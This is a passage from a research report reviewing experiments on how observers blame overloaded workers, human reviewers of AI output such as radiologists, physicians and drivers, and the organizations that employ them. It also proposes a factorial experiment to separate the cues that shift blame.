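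Some experimental evidence suggests that a relevant statistic can reduce blame on the individual. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes mock jurors who considered a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed that AI software had also missed. Half of them sided with the patient, but only a third did among jurors who learned how often the software's negative results were wrong. That figure measured the software's errors rather than the radiologist's workload, so this is an analogy, but it may have shown jurors that the task was harder than it looked, as a workload figure could.

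### Who set the load

An observer has more reason to excuse a nurse whose manager gave her eight patients than one who volunteered to take three of a colleague's patients. *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* provides an analogy. In its first experiment, most participants thought that a man ought to keep a promise he couldn't keep, but only if it was his own fault that he couldn't. The result fits Murray and colleagues' suggestion that some people made less allowance for Randy's stress because they thought he had brought it on himself.

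*Inability and obligation in moral judgment* reports a different result for obligation. Its participants were as likely to say that people had a duty when they could not act as when they could, but their judgments of blame depended heavily on ability. The two sets of experiments differ on when people still say "ought", but both suggest that people don't think inability alone removes a duty. Many observers might therefore say that the nurse should have checked the sixth patient and still excuse her for not doing so. A survey that asked only whether she should have done the check would not show that they excused her.

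Who set the workload matters even more for the case against the hospital, because a hospital that chose the staffing could have chosen differently. Texas nurses can record this information when they object to an assignment, because the Texas Board of Nursing's *Safe Harbor Quick Request Form* (2017) has a space for the name and title of whoever made the assignment. According to the Board, when a Texas committee reviews a nurse's error, it also considers whether factors beyond the nurse's control contributed.

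But the name on the form will usually be a supervisor's. She may have had to divide 24 patients among three nurses because someone above her approved only three. An observer who looks no further than the supervisor will blame a second person who could not have done much better. The surveys by Hamilton and Sanders suggest that she may also get less sympathy than the nurse.

Sometimes a worker appears to set his own workload. A radiologist paid per scan can earn more by reading faster, so someone who knows only how he is paid may conclude that he chose the pace. But if his employer would also replace him for reading fewer than 60 cases a day, he had much less choice than it seemed.

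### Whether others failed too

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed a rule for how people decide whether behaviour comes from the person or the situation. They look for a cause that is present when the behaviour occurs and absent when it does not. Kelley called this covariation, and it depends on three kinds of information:

- Consensus is whether other people behave the same way in that situation.
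- Distinctiveness is whether the person behaves this way only in that situation.
- Consistency is whether the person behaves this way each time the situation arises.

On two invented wards, nurses sometimes have five patients and sometimes eight. One nurse on each ward has missed a check, which led to harm. The table gives the share of all checks that she and her colleagues miss.

| | With five patients | With eight patients |
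|---|---|---|
| **North ward** | | |
| The nurse | 2% | 21% |
| Her colleagues | 2% | 20% |
| **South ward** | | |
| The nurse | 20% | 21% |
| Her colleagues | 2% | 3% |

With eight patients, both nurses miss 21% of their checks. On the north ward, the nurse's colleagues miss almost as many (high consensus), and she misses very few when she has only five patients (high distinctiveness). Her misses occur mostly when the load is high, so by Kelley's rule an observer should attribute them to the load. On the south ward, the nurse's colleagues cope with eight patients (low consensus), and she misses a fifth of her checks even with five (low distinctiveness), so an observer should attribute the misses to her. If these rates hold month after month, consistency is high on both wards.

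The colleagues' results also help show, roughly, whether a load is impossible. At a load ratio of 1.25, even a perfect nurse who takes the proper time over each check has to leave a fifth of them undone, which is about the share missed on the north ward. If colleagues on the south ward miss only 3%, either their eight patients need less time, or the nurses are rushing checks or recording some they never made.

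Consensus is hard to see in practice because most missed checks do no harm. Suppose ten nurses on the north ward each have eight patients and 1,000 checks to make, and each misses 200. If one missed check in 500 harms a patient, the 2,000 misses will lead to about four incidents. With four incidents, at least six of the nurses will have a clean record, although all ten miss checks equally often. Someone who reads only the incident reports will conclude that most nurses manage the workload. To see how many nurses miss checks, the hospital would have to count the harmless misses too.

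Many organizations with a just-culture policy use a simpler version of consensus called the substitution test. Investigators consider whether a colleague with similar training and experience would have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, they have little reason to punish the person who made it.

Whether a colleague would have done better depends on which circumstances investigators include. The manager in the AJN Off the Charts account left out the third patient, so any colleague she imagined in the nurse's place had only one medication to give. Knowing how the case ended can also affect the answer. In the Georgia lawsuit, a second radiologist read the same spine scan and reported possible fractures, which seems to suggest that a colleague would have done better. The defence objected that this radiologist already knew the patient had done badly. A fairer test would be to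 include the scan in an ordinary night's queue for several radiologists who had never heard of the case.

The Brown University experiment also suggests that comparison with someone who succeeded can hurt a person's defence. Bernstein, one of the researchers, says AI damaged the radiologist's defence when it had found the problem he missed. AI is only an analogy for a human colleague, because software does not get tired or have a queue of other patients.

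Even when an overseer clearly passes the substitution test, blame may not shift to the organization. A colleague would also have missed the check if a snowstorm, rather than the organization, had caused the shortage. The law can also excuse the person without holding the organization liable. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists navigate perilous malpractice trends* describes a case in which a jury decided that a radiologist had taken reasonable care, though he had not been perfect. That ended the claim against him and those against the companies he was linked to, because those claims depended on his negligence. To hold a hospital liable for an impossible workload, a family would need a separate claim about the staffing itself.

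### Warnings the organization ignored

If someone warned the hospital that a ward had too few nurses, the hospital can't easily claim it didn't foresee the harm. The warning does less to excuse the nurse, because it doesn't change how much she could do. But it makes the overload more believable, since somebody reported it before anyone needed an excuse.

The closest experiment is about a car company's safety decision. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) reviews two of his own studies, in which adults eligible for jury service considered a vehicle with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have cost the company $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths. The victims' families had already won $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.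 In one version, a staff engineer had compared the costs and benefits of a safer design, but the company said it had never used his analysis. Among participants who read this version, 89% favoured punitive damages, and the median award was $3 million. When the company had done no analysis, 85% favoured punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million.

This may mean that people punish a company more for ignoring its own staff, but the engineer had not necessarily warned anyone. His cost-benefit study may well have recommended leaving the design alone, since each life saved would have cost $4 million. The two versions also came from separate studies, and their results differed by only four percentage points. Participants did not rate any individual, so the experiment cannot show whether an ignored warning would reduce the blame on a nurse.

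Published research may count as a warning to every hospital. AJN Off the Charts cites a report in which Linda Aiken and colleagues predicted 10.6% to 13.9% lower mortality with appropriate staffing. But a manager can dismiss a general finding like this more easily than a letter about her own ward.

Warnings also look clearer after a death. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert describes hindsight bias as the tendency to think an event was more likely than it had seemed before it happened. He criticizes two researchers who used the bias to argue that juries set punitive damages badly, but it could still affect how people read an earlier warning. Suppose a hospital receives 50 complaints about staffing in a year and a patient dies after one of them. That complaint will look decisive, although nobody could have told it apart from the other 49 at the time. The hospital would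 deserve more blame if it had ignored all 50.

An organization can make sure there are no warnings to find. At General Motors, Viscusi reports, officials were told not to use the word "defect", and managers had a habit known as the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done, knowing that nobody would do it. Organizations can also control what outsiders learn afterwards. In the RaDonda Vaught case, Fortune (2022) reports that Vanderbilt, the medical center where she worked, did not tell state or federal officials about the medication error, although the law required it to, and that its settlement barred the patient's family from discussing the error publicly.

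### A savings motive

When a hospital cuts a nursing post to save money, many people dislike its motive. The motive doesn't affect the nurse's workload, so if observers judge the hospital and the nurse separately, a savings motive should increase the hospital's blame without changing the nurse's.

The first of Viscusi's studies, originally reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), tested how people respond when a company openly weighs safety against cost. Its 489 participants read different versions of the case about the electrical system. In some versions, the company had put a value on each life and concluded that the safer design was not worth $40 million. The last row of the table comes from the follow-up study.

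| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the amount of the compensation | Unchanged | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as the US road safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Made the comparison and explained how similar ones had improved its vehicles | 76% | $1 million |

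The company that put the highest value on a life received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that participants used that value as an anchor and felt they had to exceed it. If so, the penalties are a poor measure of blame, because some of the increase came from anchoring and not from anger at the company.

Viscusi's reports also differ on whether weighing costs against safety made punitive damages more frequent. The 2000 abstract says it did, whereas the 2015 account describes larger awards but no change in how many people favoured them. The effect on the size of awards is therefore the more reliable finding.

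Commentators disagree about whether jurors are wrong to punish companies for weighing safety against cost. Viscusi thinks they are, since companies cannot make products safer without considering costs. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replies that the jurors' reaction is unsurprising, given the outrage when Ford weighed the costs and decided against an $11 safety change to the Pinto. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviews a book that includes Viscusi's work and notes that ExxonMobil paid for part of the research. He accepts most of the findings but objects that the researchers judge punitive damages by whether they deter harm efficiently and ignore retribution. In his view, participants who punished a company for putting a price on lives may have been expressing a moral judgment rather than making an error.

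The company kept a cheaper design in all of these versions, so none of them isolates the motive. In another version, where preventing each death would have cost $1 million instead of $4 million, slightly more participants favoured punitive damages (92% against 85%), but the median award was the same. Participants seem to have cared less about how much the company saved than about whether it had done the calculation openly. The study applies to overload only by analogy, and because participants judged only the company, it doesn't show whether people would excuse an employee.

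Knowing that an organization wanted to save money can also make a death seem cheaper to prevent than it was. In 1994, a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A better latch would have cost about 50 cents per vehicle, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi argues that jurors in such cases compare the price of one part with one identifiable death. Similarly, someone might compare a patient's life with the cost of one more nurse for one night. But the hospital could not know which night would matter, so it would have to add a nurse every night, which would cost $219,000 a year at $600 a shift. The hospital may still have been wrong not to pay that amount.

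Viscusi's results also suggest that hospitals have a reason not to calculate their load ratios. A hospital that calculates a ratio of 1.25 and decides it cannot afford another nurse may face a larger penalty than one that never calculated it. To fix this, Viscusi wants to bar plaintiffs from introducing a company's risk analysis in court if the analysis meets certain standards. That would encourage hospital managers to measure the load, but it could also keep the best evidence of overload from a family that sued.

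### Whether the person could refuse or object

An observer may think a nurse accepted the risk if she could have refused the eight patients without penalty. If she would have lost her job for refusing, she has a better excuse and the hospital is more open to blame. In an analogous case, students in the hijacking study held Bill less responsible when he had less freedom to disobey.

The Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020) describes a procedure for nurses who object to an assignment but may still have to carry it out. A nurse who believes an assignment would violate her duty to a patient can request "safe harbor", which means a committee of peers reviews the assignment. She must make the request before she starts the work, or when the assignment changes in a way that could harm patients. She notifies her supervisor in writing, or orally if patients need her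 immediately, and completes a detailed account before she leaves work. If she acts in good faith and follows the procedure, the board cannot discipline her for the assignment and her employer may not retaliate. The procedure applies only where the employer is large enough to need a peer review committee.

She can usually do the work while the committee decides, unless it involves unprofessional or criminal conduct, or tasks for which she lacks the basic skills. An impossible workload of ordinary patients may involve neither, because she is competent to look after each of them. She can therefore object to having eight patients and still care for all eight as well as time allows. That is often better for them than a refusal, which could leave them with nobody.

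A nurse's objection shows an observer that she recognized the danger in advance and that her supervisor knew about it before anything went wrong. Her request is valid even if the supervisor refuses to sign the form. But the forms stay between the nurse and her employer, and the Texas Board of Nursing asks nurses not to send them in, so a patient's family may never learn that she objected.

A procedure for objecting can also hurt nurses who don't use it. A lawyer can more easily present a nurse's silence as agreement if she had a way to object, although she may have been too busy or too worried about her job to file anything. If the paperwork takes 15 minutes, a nurse with 600 minutes of work in a 480-minute shift now has 615, and her load ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.28. A nurse who objects has also put in writing that she knew the ward was unsafe, and some observers may hold that against her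 if she keeps working.

The Texas rules protect a nurse from her employer and the licensing board, but they are not evidence that relatives, jurors or the public would excuse her. None of the experiments found for this report tested whether they would.

### How good the evidence is

The table shows how strong the best evidence is that each cue leads people to excuse the individual and, separately, to blame the organization. No cue has been tested for either party in a direct experiment, which would vary the cue in a story about overload and measure how much people blame that party.

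| Cue | Excuses the individual | Charges the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Load figure with a benchmark | Analogy: AI error rates in the Brown University experiment. In the Georgia case, a benchmark counted against the radiologist | None |
| Who set the load | Analogy: people unable to keep a promise | Analogy: hijackers who left Bill less choice |
| Others failed too | Analogy: AI that missed the same bleed or found it | Case, against a transfer: clearing a radiologist also cleared the companies |
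| Ignored warnings | None | Analogy: the unused engineer's study |
| Savings motive | None | Analogy: companies that weighed lives against costs |
| Could refuse or object | Analogy: coercion in the hijacking study | None for formal objections |

### An experiment that would separate the cues

In real cases the cues arrive together. A hospital that cut a post to save money has often ignored a warning too, so nobody can tell which fact changed an observer's mind. A factorial experiment solves this by using every combination of the details it varies. The story would be about a nurse who misses a check on a short-staffed ward, after which a patient deteriorates. These details would change:

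| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| Load figure | None; she spent 60 minutes on each patient; the same, plus the information that she had eight patients who each needed 75 minutes |
| Source of the shortage | A snowstorm kept two colleagues at home; the hospital had moved two nurses to a busier ward; the hospital had cut two posts to save money |
| Other nurses | They completed their checks; most of them missed some |
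| Warning | None; an audit had told the hospital a month earlier that the ward had too few nurses |
| Objection | None; she objected in writing and her supervisor told her to carry on |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 versions. The source of the shortage combines two cues because a savings motive makes sense only if the hospital caused the shortage. The warning comes from an audit so that it stays separate from the nurse's own objection.

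Each participant would read one version, as someone following a real case would, and then rate the nurse, the supervisor and the hospital separately from 0 to 100. A pilot study should check that the nurse's average rating starts near the middle of the scale.

The experiment would not need many people for each version, because every comparison pools all the versions that share a detail. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level:

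participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / 5)² = 392

Two of the details have three versions each, so the experiment would need 3 × 392 = 1,176 participants, or about 16 for each story. It would need roughly 3,100 participants to test whether one two-version detail changes the effect of another by 5 points, such as whether an objection helps the nurse more when an audit had already supported her.

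If participants blamed the nurse more when they read only that she spent 60 minutes on each patient, and less when they also learned how much care the patients needed, the time alone would have made her look hasty, as it did the Florida radiologist. If people judge each party by what it could have done, they should blame the hospital more for cutting posts to save money than for moving nurses to a busier ward, but blame the nurse equally in both cases. Her workload was the same in both, so if participants blamed her less when the hospital cut posts, it would mean they excused her because they disliked the hospital's motive.

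## Experiments on blame for humans who oversee AI

When a reviewer misses a mistake by an AI system, observers can blame the AI and its developer as well as the reviewer and her employer. Madeleine Elish proposed that a human operator may absorb blame that would otherwise reach the organizations behind an automated system. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure of a system that he or she barely controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

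This hypothesis makes two claims that researchers can test separately, that observers blame operators more than their control justifies and that the organization gets less blame as a result. None of the studies below varied a reviewer's workload, so they are analogies for overload. They are close analogies because most of them involve someone who is supposed to check or correct a machine.

### Hospitals that use AI

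Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, tested how people judge a hospital when medical care injures a patient. In their first experiment, 299 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom, considered harm caused by an AI system, a physician, or the two working together. A second experiment with 602 people compared three ways of working together, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes:

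- In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the physician has only a limited oversight role.
- In sequential collaboration, the AI produces a result and the physician then reviews it or builds on it.
- In interactive collaboration, the physician makes an independent assessment and works the AI's contribution into it.

The table gives average ratings, adjusted for participants' countries. Higher numbers mean more responsibility or a greater likelihood of acting against the hospital.

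| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| AI alone | 5.80 | 5.88 | 5.46 |
| AI and physician | 5.10 | 5.11 | 4.82 |
| Physician alone | 4.67 | 4.57 | 4.23 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
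| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

People held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved, unless the physician had worked interactively with it. The physician's role in the autonomous version is the closest to that of an overloaded reviewer, who is nominally in charge but can do little more than glance at each result. People held the hospital about as responsible in that version as when the AI worked alone, which counts against the claim that a token overseer shields the organization from blame.

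But all three outcomes that Choi and colleagues report concern the hospital. Without a rating for the physician, we can't tell whether the blame the hospital avoided through interactive collaboration went to the physician or disappeared. If it went to the physician, working closely with the AI would protect the hospital but increase the blame on the physician.

Participants also knew how small the physician's role was in the autonomous version. After a real injury, a hospital could truthfully announce that a physician had reviewed every result, and the public would imagine a more thorough review than the one that took place. Cambridge Judge Business School reports a suggestion from the research that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is reasonable advice where physicians make their own assessments, but if they have too little time to do so, following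 it would hide their overload from the people judging them.

Surveys also suggest that the public holds the hospital responsible when nobody oversees its AI. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 110 of 146 parents and carers (75%) agreed that a hospital should be held responsible for inaccurate results if it used AI without human supervision. In an earlier survey of young people by the same researchers, 66% agreed. Neither figure measures how much responsibility people would assign to the hospital if the AI had an overloaded human supervisor.

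### Radiologists who overrule the AI

Mock-jury research on radiologists has the opposite gap, because participants judged the radiologist but not the employer. In the Brown University experiments, 652 people considered a missed brain bleed and another 682 considered a missed cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. Learning how often the AI was wrong made jurors more lenient. The experiments also tested how the AI's reading of the scan affected jurors' decisions, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results.

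| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the problem, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the problem, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

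Jurors were much more likely to side against the radiologist for missing the bleed when an AI had found it, but an AI that also missed it made no significant difference. Using an AI could therefore hurt the radiologist's defence, and it did little to help unless jurors knew the AI's error rate.

The researchers suggest that reminding people of the AI's random mistakes makes them more forgiving of the radiologist's. The 50% figure may also have helped the radiologist because dismissing an alarm is not obviously careless if half of the AI's alarms are false. In the cancer case, error rates made a difference of only 6 or 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people per version.

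False alarms also add to a reviewer's workload, because she has to examine two alarms to find each real problem. Jurors did not learn how many alarms the radiologist received, so they could not take the extra work into account.

A later experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026), reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used the brain-bleed case to test whether the radiologist's way of working matters. A 50-year-old patient arrived at an emergency department with neurological symptoms, and the AI correctly marked the brain scan as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it.

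Among jurors told that the scan was read once, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told it was read twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient when there was no AI. Comparing different experiments is risky, but reading the scan twice seems to have removed most of the penalty for overruling a correct AI.

The experiment did not investigate why, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is odd because the radiologist overruled the machine. Jurors may have thought it careless to dismiss a warning after one look.

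Whatever the reason, this defence takes time. Suppose a radiologist has a load ratio of 0.7 when reading each scan once. If a second reading takes as long as the first, the ratio rises to 1.4, and at least 29% of the scans must wait or go unread. An employer that required two readings without shortening the queue would make the radiologist easier to defend over the scans that were read, but would leave other patients' scans unread. It is also unknown whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the problem too (AJMC, 2026).

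Overruling an AI can also count against physicians who choose treatments. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. They then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

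| Dose the physician gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement added 0.42 points for either dose. Among German adults, it made a significant difference for the standard dose (5.24 against 4.94) but not for the nonstandard one (4.80 against 4.73). Every version included the AI, so the study cannot show whether agreeing with an AI protects a physician or disagreeing with it does harm. The radiology experiments, which included a version without AI, suggest that the difference comes mostly from the harm of disagreeing.

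These judgments give overseers a reason to go along with the AI. Baird, one of the Brown University researchers, told Penn State Health News that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with the AI, because it will count against them if they disagree and are wrong. He thinks this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. For a reviewer with too little time, approving the AI's output may be the fastest choice and the easiest to defend, even though it defeats the purpose of having a reviewer.

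Doctors who use AI to look for abnormalities during colonoscopies have reported similar concerns in surveys, which don't test how others would blame them. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys in which 132 of 275 respondents were concerned about a lack of accountability if the AI contributed to a misdiagnosis. The share ranged from 12% in one survey to 85% in another.

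### Drivers who must take over at once

A partially automated car can drive itself for long periods, but the driver must be ready to take over if the automation fails. People find it hard to take control immediately after a long stretch with nothing to do. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) argue that it is unreasonable to expect such vigilance from drivers, and test whom people blame when a driver's vigilance fails.

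In TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mostly blamed the driver, even though they recognized that the driver was less able to avoid the crash. This is the best support for the first claim of the moral crumple zone. Correspondence bias would instead predict that participants overlook the driver's limited capacity.

They may nevertheless have excused the driver in part, since a driver could lose a third of the blame and still have the largest share. SciencePod's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a summary of the paper, lists the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer as the parties judged, and says the researchers varied the driver's distraction and its source. Distraction takes up attention, as a heavy workload does, but a driver has only one road to watch. Unlike an employer, the manufacturer does not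 decide when the driver works or how long the journey is.

Young (2022) contrasts the finding with people's views of other cars. When a car hits a pedestrian, people blame the driver if the car is ordinary and the manufacturer if it is fully automated. They seem to blame the driver of a partially automated car much as they would an ordinary driver, although the car does most of the driving. One explanation is that observers can see the driver's duty to watch the road, like a nurse's or a controller's duty, more easily than they can see how hard it is to meet.

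A limited search found no replication of the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, but related research has more mixed results. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews several of these studies. Zhai and colleagues found that people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. In another study, people assigned some responsibility even to occupants of fully automated cars who had no direct control, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by an automated vehicle than for one caused by a human driver.

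The finding about foresight could matter for overload, because a reviewer may well know when her shift begins that she cannot check every case.

### Splitting fault between a person and a machine

In two further studies, participants divided responsibility between people and AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants, about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. An investigation found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants were not told which member was at fault. They then rated responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee).

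Participants consistently put more responsibility on the employee when the teammate was an AI. In the second experiment, which had 602 participants, they rated the employee's responsibility for a serious error at about 65 on average with an AI and 51 with a colleague. The gap was almost the same for a minor filing error. When participants in the first experiment imagined being the employee, they also rated their own responsibility higher with an AI (47.81) than with a colleague (40.81).

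The scale has the same flaw as dividing 100 points between a nurse and a hospital, so this apparent moral crumple zone may only mean that participants blamed the AI less than they would have blamed a second person. If they had rated each party separately and given the employee 60 in both cases, a colleague 60 and an AI 30, the employee's share would still have risen from 50% to 67%. The scale also gave participants no way to blame the bank.

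Nyilasy and colleagues think people see the AI as less free to choose how to act. Participants in the second experiment rated the employee as more autonomous than the AI, and statistically this difference accounted for 5.33 of the 12.15 points by which the employee's share rose. But they rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, on similar scales, so their autonomy ratings may partly reflect the responsibility they had just assigned.

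If the explanation is correct, observers should be more lenient when they can see how little freedom the human had. Nyilasy and colleagues propose testing this by describing the human as bound by procedures, but they did not do so in their experiments. For an overloaded reviewer, the description would have to include the number of cases and the time available for each.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how people reassign blame they first place on an AI. An AI is not a legal person, so a court cannot find it at fault. In the study, 199 US mock jurors each judged two of four cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer (the company that offered the AI), the user and the AI, then had to divide it again without the AI.

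Thirty-six percent of the jurors assigned the AI some fault in at least one case, but they differed in what they did with that fault afterwards. Three of them first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, then ended with different divisions.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
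| Another juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI's 15% share of the fault to the company that deployed it. The second divided the 15% among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, so the user's share rose from 35% to 35 / 85 = 41%. The third cut the deployer's share and increased the shares of the victim and the user by more than 15%.

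Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that falls on the victim or the user instead of the deployer. If the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, some leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). If dividing it proportionally is acceptable, excess fault leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that some people blamed the user or the victim disproportionately, because the higher figure also includes people who kept the proportions the same.

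The user in these cases was using an AI rather than working as its reviewer, and had not been given too much to check. But the jurors' reasoning is also relevant to the theory of blame by Malle and colleagues, in which obligation and capacity matter once someone has caused unintended harm. Before assigning fault, jurors said whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. In the second round, when they thought one party met more of these conditions than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with the 58% expected if the shares of fault were shuffled at random.

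By this reasoning, someone who thinks a reviewer had a duty but no capacity, while her employer had both, should not blame the reviewer more than the employer. This is more encouraging for overloaded reviewers than Mandel's finding that only causal impact predicted blame. But the jurors had just answered questions about duty and capacity, which may have made them apply those ideas more consistently than people usually do.

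The law can also make an employer pay for fault that jurors assign to an employee. In one Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%, enough to make it potentially liable for all of the damages.

### How responsible overseers feel

Overseers may judge themselves differently from how others would judge them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with up to seven seconds in each to choose an action or reject them all. An AI left some participants with all six possible actions and limited others to four, two or one by blocking those it classed as unsafe. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they chose. Participants then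 rated their own moral responsibility, the AI's and its developer's.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Reducing the options therefore had no detectable effect until participants had no real choice left. They could still reject the one remaining action, but this would not have saved the drone, and participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of all decisions.

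In the drone experiment, people who seemed to have a choice felt more responsible for the last crash, even though nobody could have prevented it. An overloaded reviewer also seems to have a choice, because she can approve or reject each case she opens, but she cannot get through all of them. If the drone result carries over, she may feel responsible for a miss that her workload made unavoidable. However, the experiment varied the number of available actions, not the number of drones or the time for each decision.

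Faas and colleagues write in their summary that participants' views of the AI and the developer did not change with the number of actions. Their detailed results support this for the developer, but ratings of the AI's responsibility showed a statistically significant difference between participants with one action and those with six. Because ratings of the developer did not detectably change, the overseers seem to have excused themselves from responsibility rather than transferred it. Participants did not rate the overseer's employer, which Faas and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

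*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, did not find the expected relationship between how often drivers took over and how responsible they felt. In exploratory results, drivers seemed more aware of their responsibility when they intervened late or strongly. If so, a reviewer who mostly approves outputs with a click may feel less responsible than one who often has to correct them, even though observers would hold both to the same duty.

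### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different people.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Whose blame or conduct participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Harm involving AI and harm involving only a physician | The hospital |
| Brown University | An AI that found the problem, one that missed it, and no AI | The radiologist |
| Bernstein and colleagues | One reading and two | The radiologist |
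| Tacconelli and colleagues | Accepting and rejecting an AI's advice | The physician |
| Beckers and colleagues | Drivers with and without distractions | The driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | An AI teammate and a human one | The employee and the teammate, on one scale |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Fault before and after removing the AI | The victim, the deployer, the user and, at first, the AI |
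| Faas and colleagues | One, two, four or six available actions | The participants themselves, the AI and the developer |

Choi and colleagues found that people held the organization more responsible when AI was involved, while Nyilasy and colleagues found that people assigned the human employee a larger share of the responsibility. Both could be true of the same error. Customers might blame a bank more if it used an AI instead of a second loan officer, and also hold the remaining loan officer more responsible than the AI.

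Studies of whether people blame machines more than humans also differ in this way. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when it and the human both made mistakes. In the earlier experiment on simple and complex traffic, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Awad and colleagues compared two drivers sharing a car, one of whom may be there to correct the other, while the earlier experiment compared separate drivers without partners.

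People judged the radiologist most harshly for rejecting a correct warning from the AI, whereas people blamed the driver when the automation failed and left almost no time to react. An overloaded reviewer is more like the driver if the AI makes a mistake in a case she never has time to open. If a second system flags the mistake and she dismisses the warning, she is more like the radiologist, because she had a chance to act on that case, however many others were waiting.

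The drone overseers' lower sense of responsibility is also consistent with the harsh view of drivers. The overseers had only one available action, so their lack of choice was obvious, while slow reactions are a matter of degree. People also tend to judge themselves more leniently than others. In the last experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants paired with an AI rated their own responsibility at 55.64 and another employee's at 64.10. An employer that asked only its reviewers how responsible they felt would therefore probably underestimate how much the public would blame those reviewers.

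## Would blame move for one person reviewing many AI agents?

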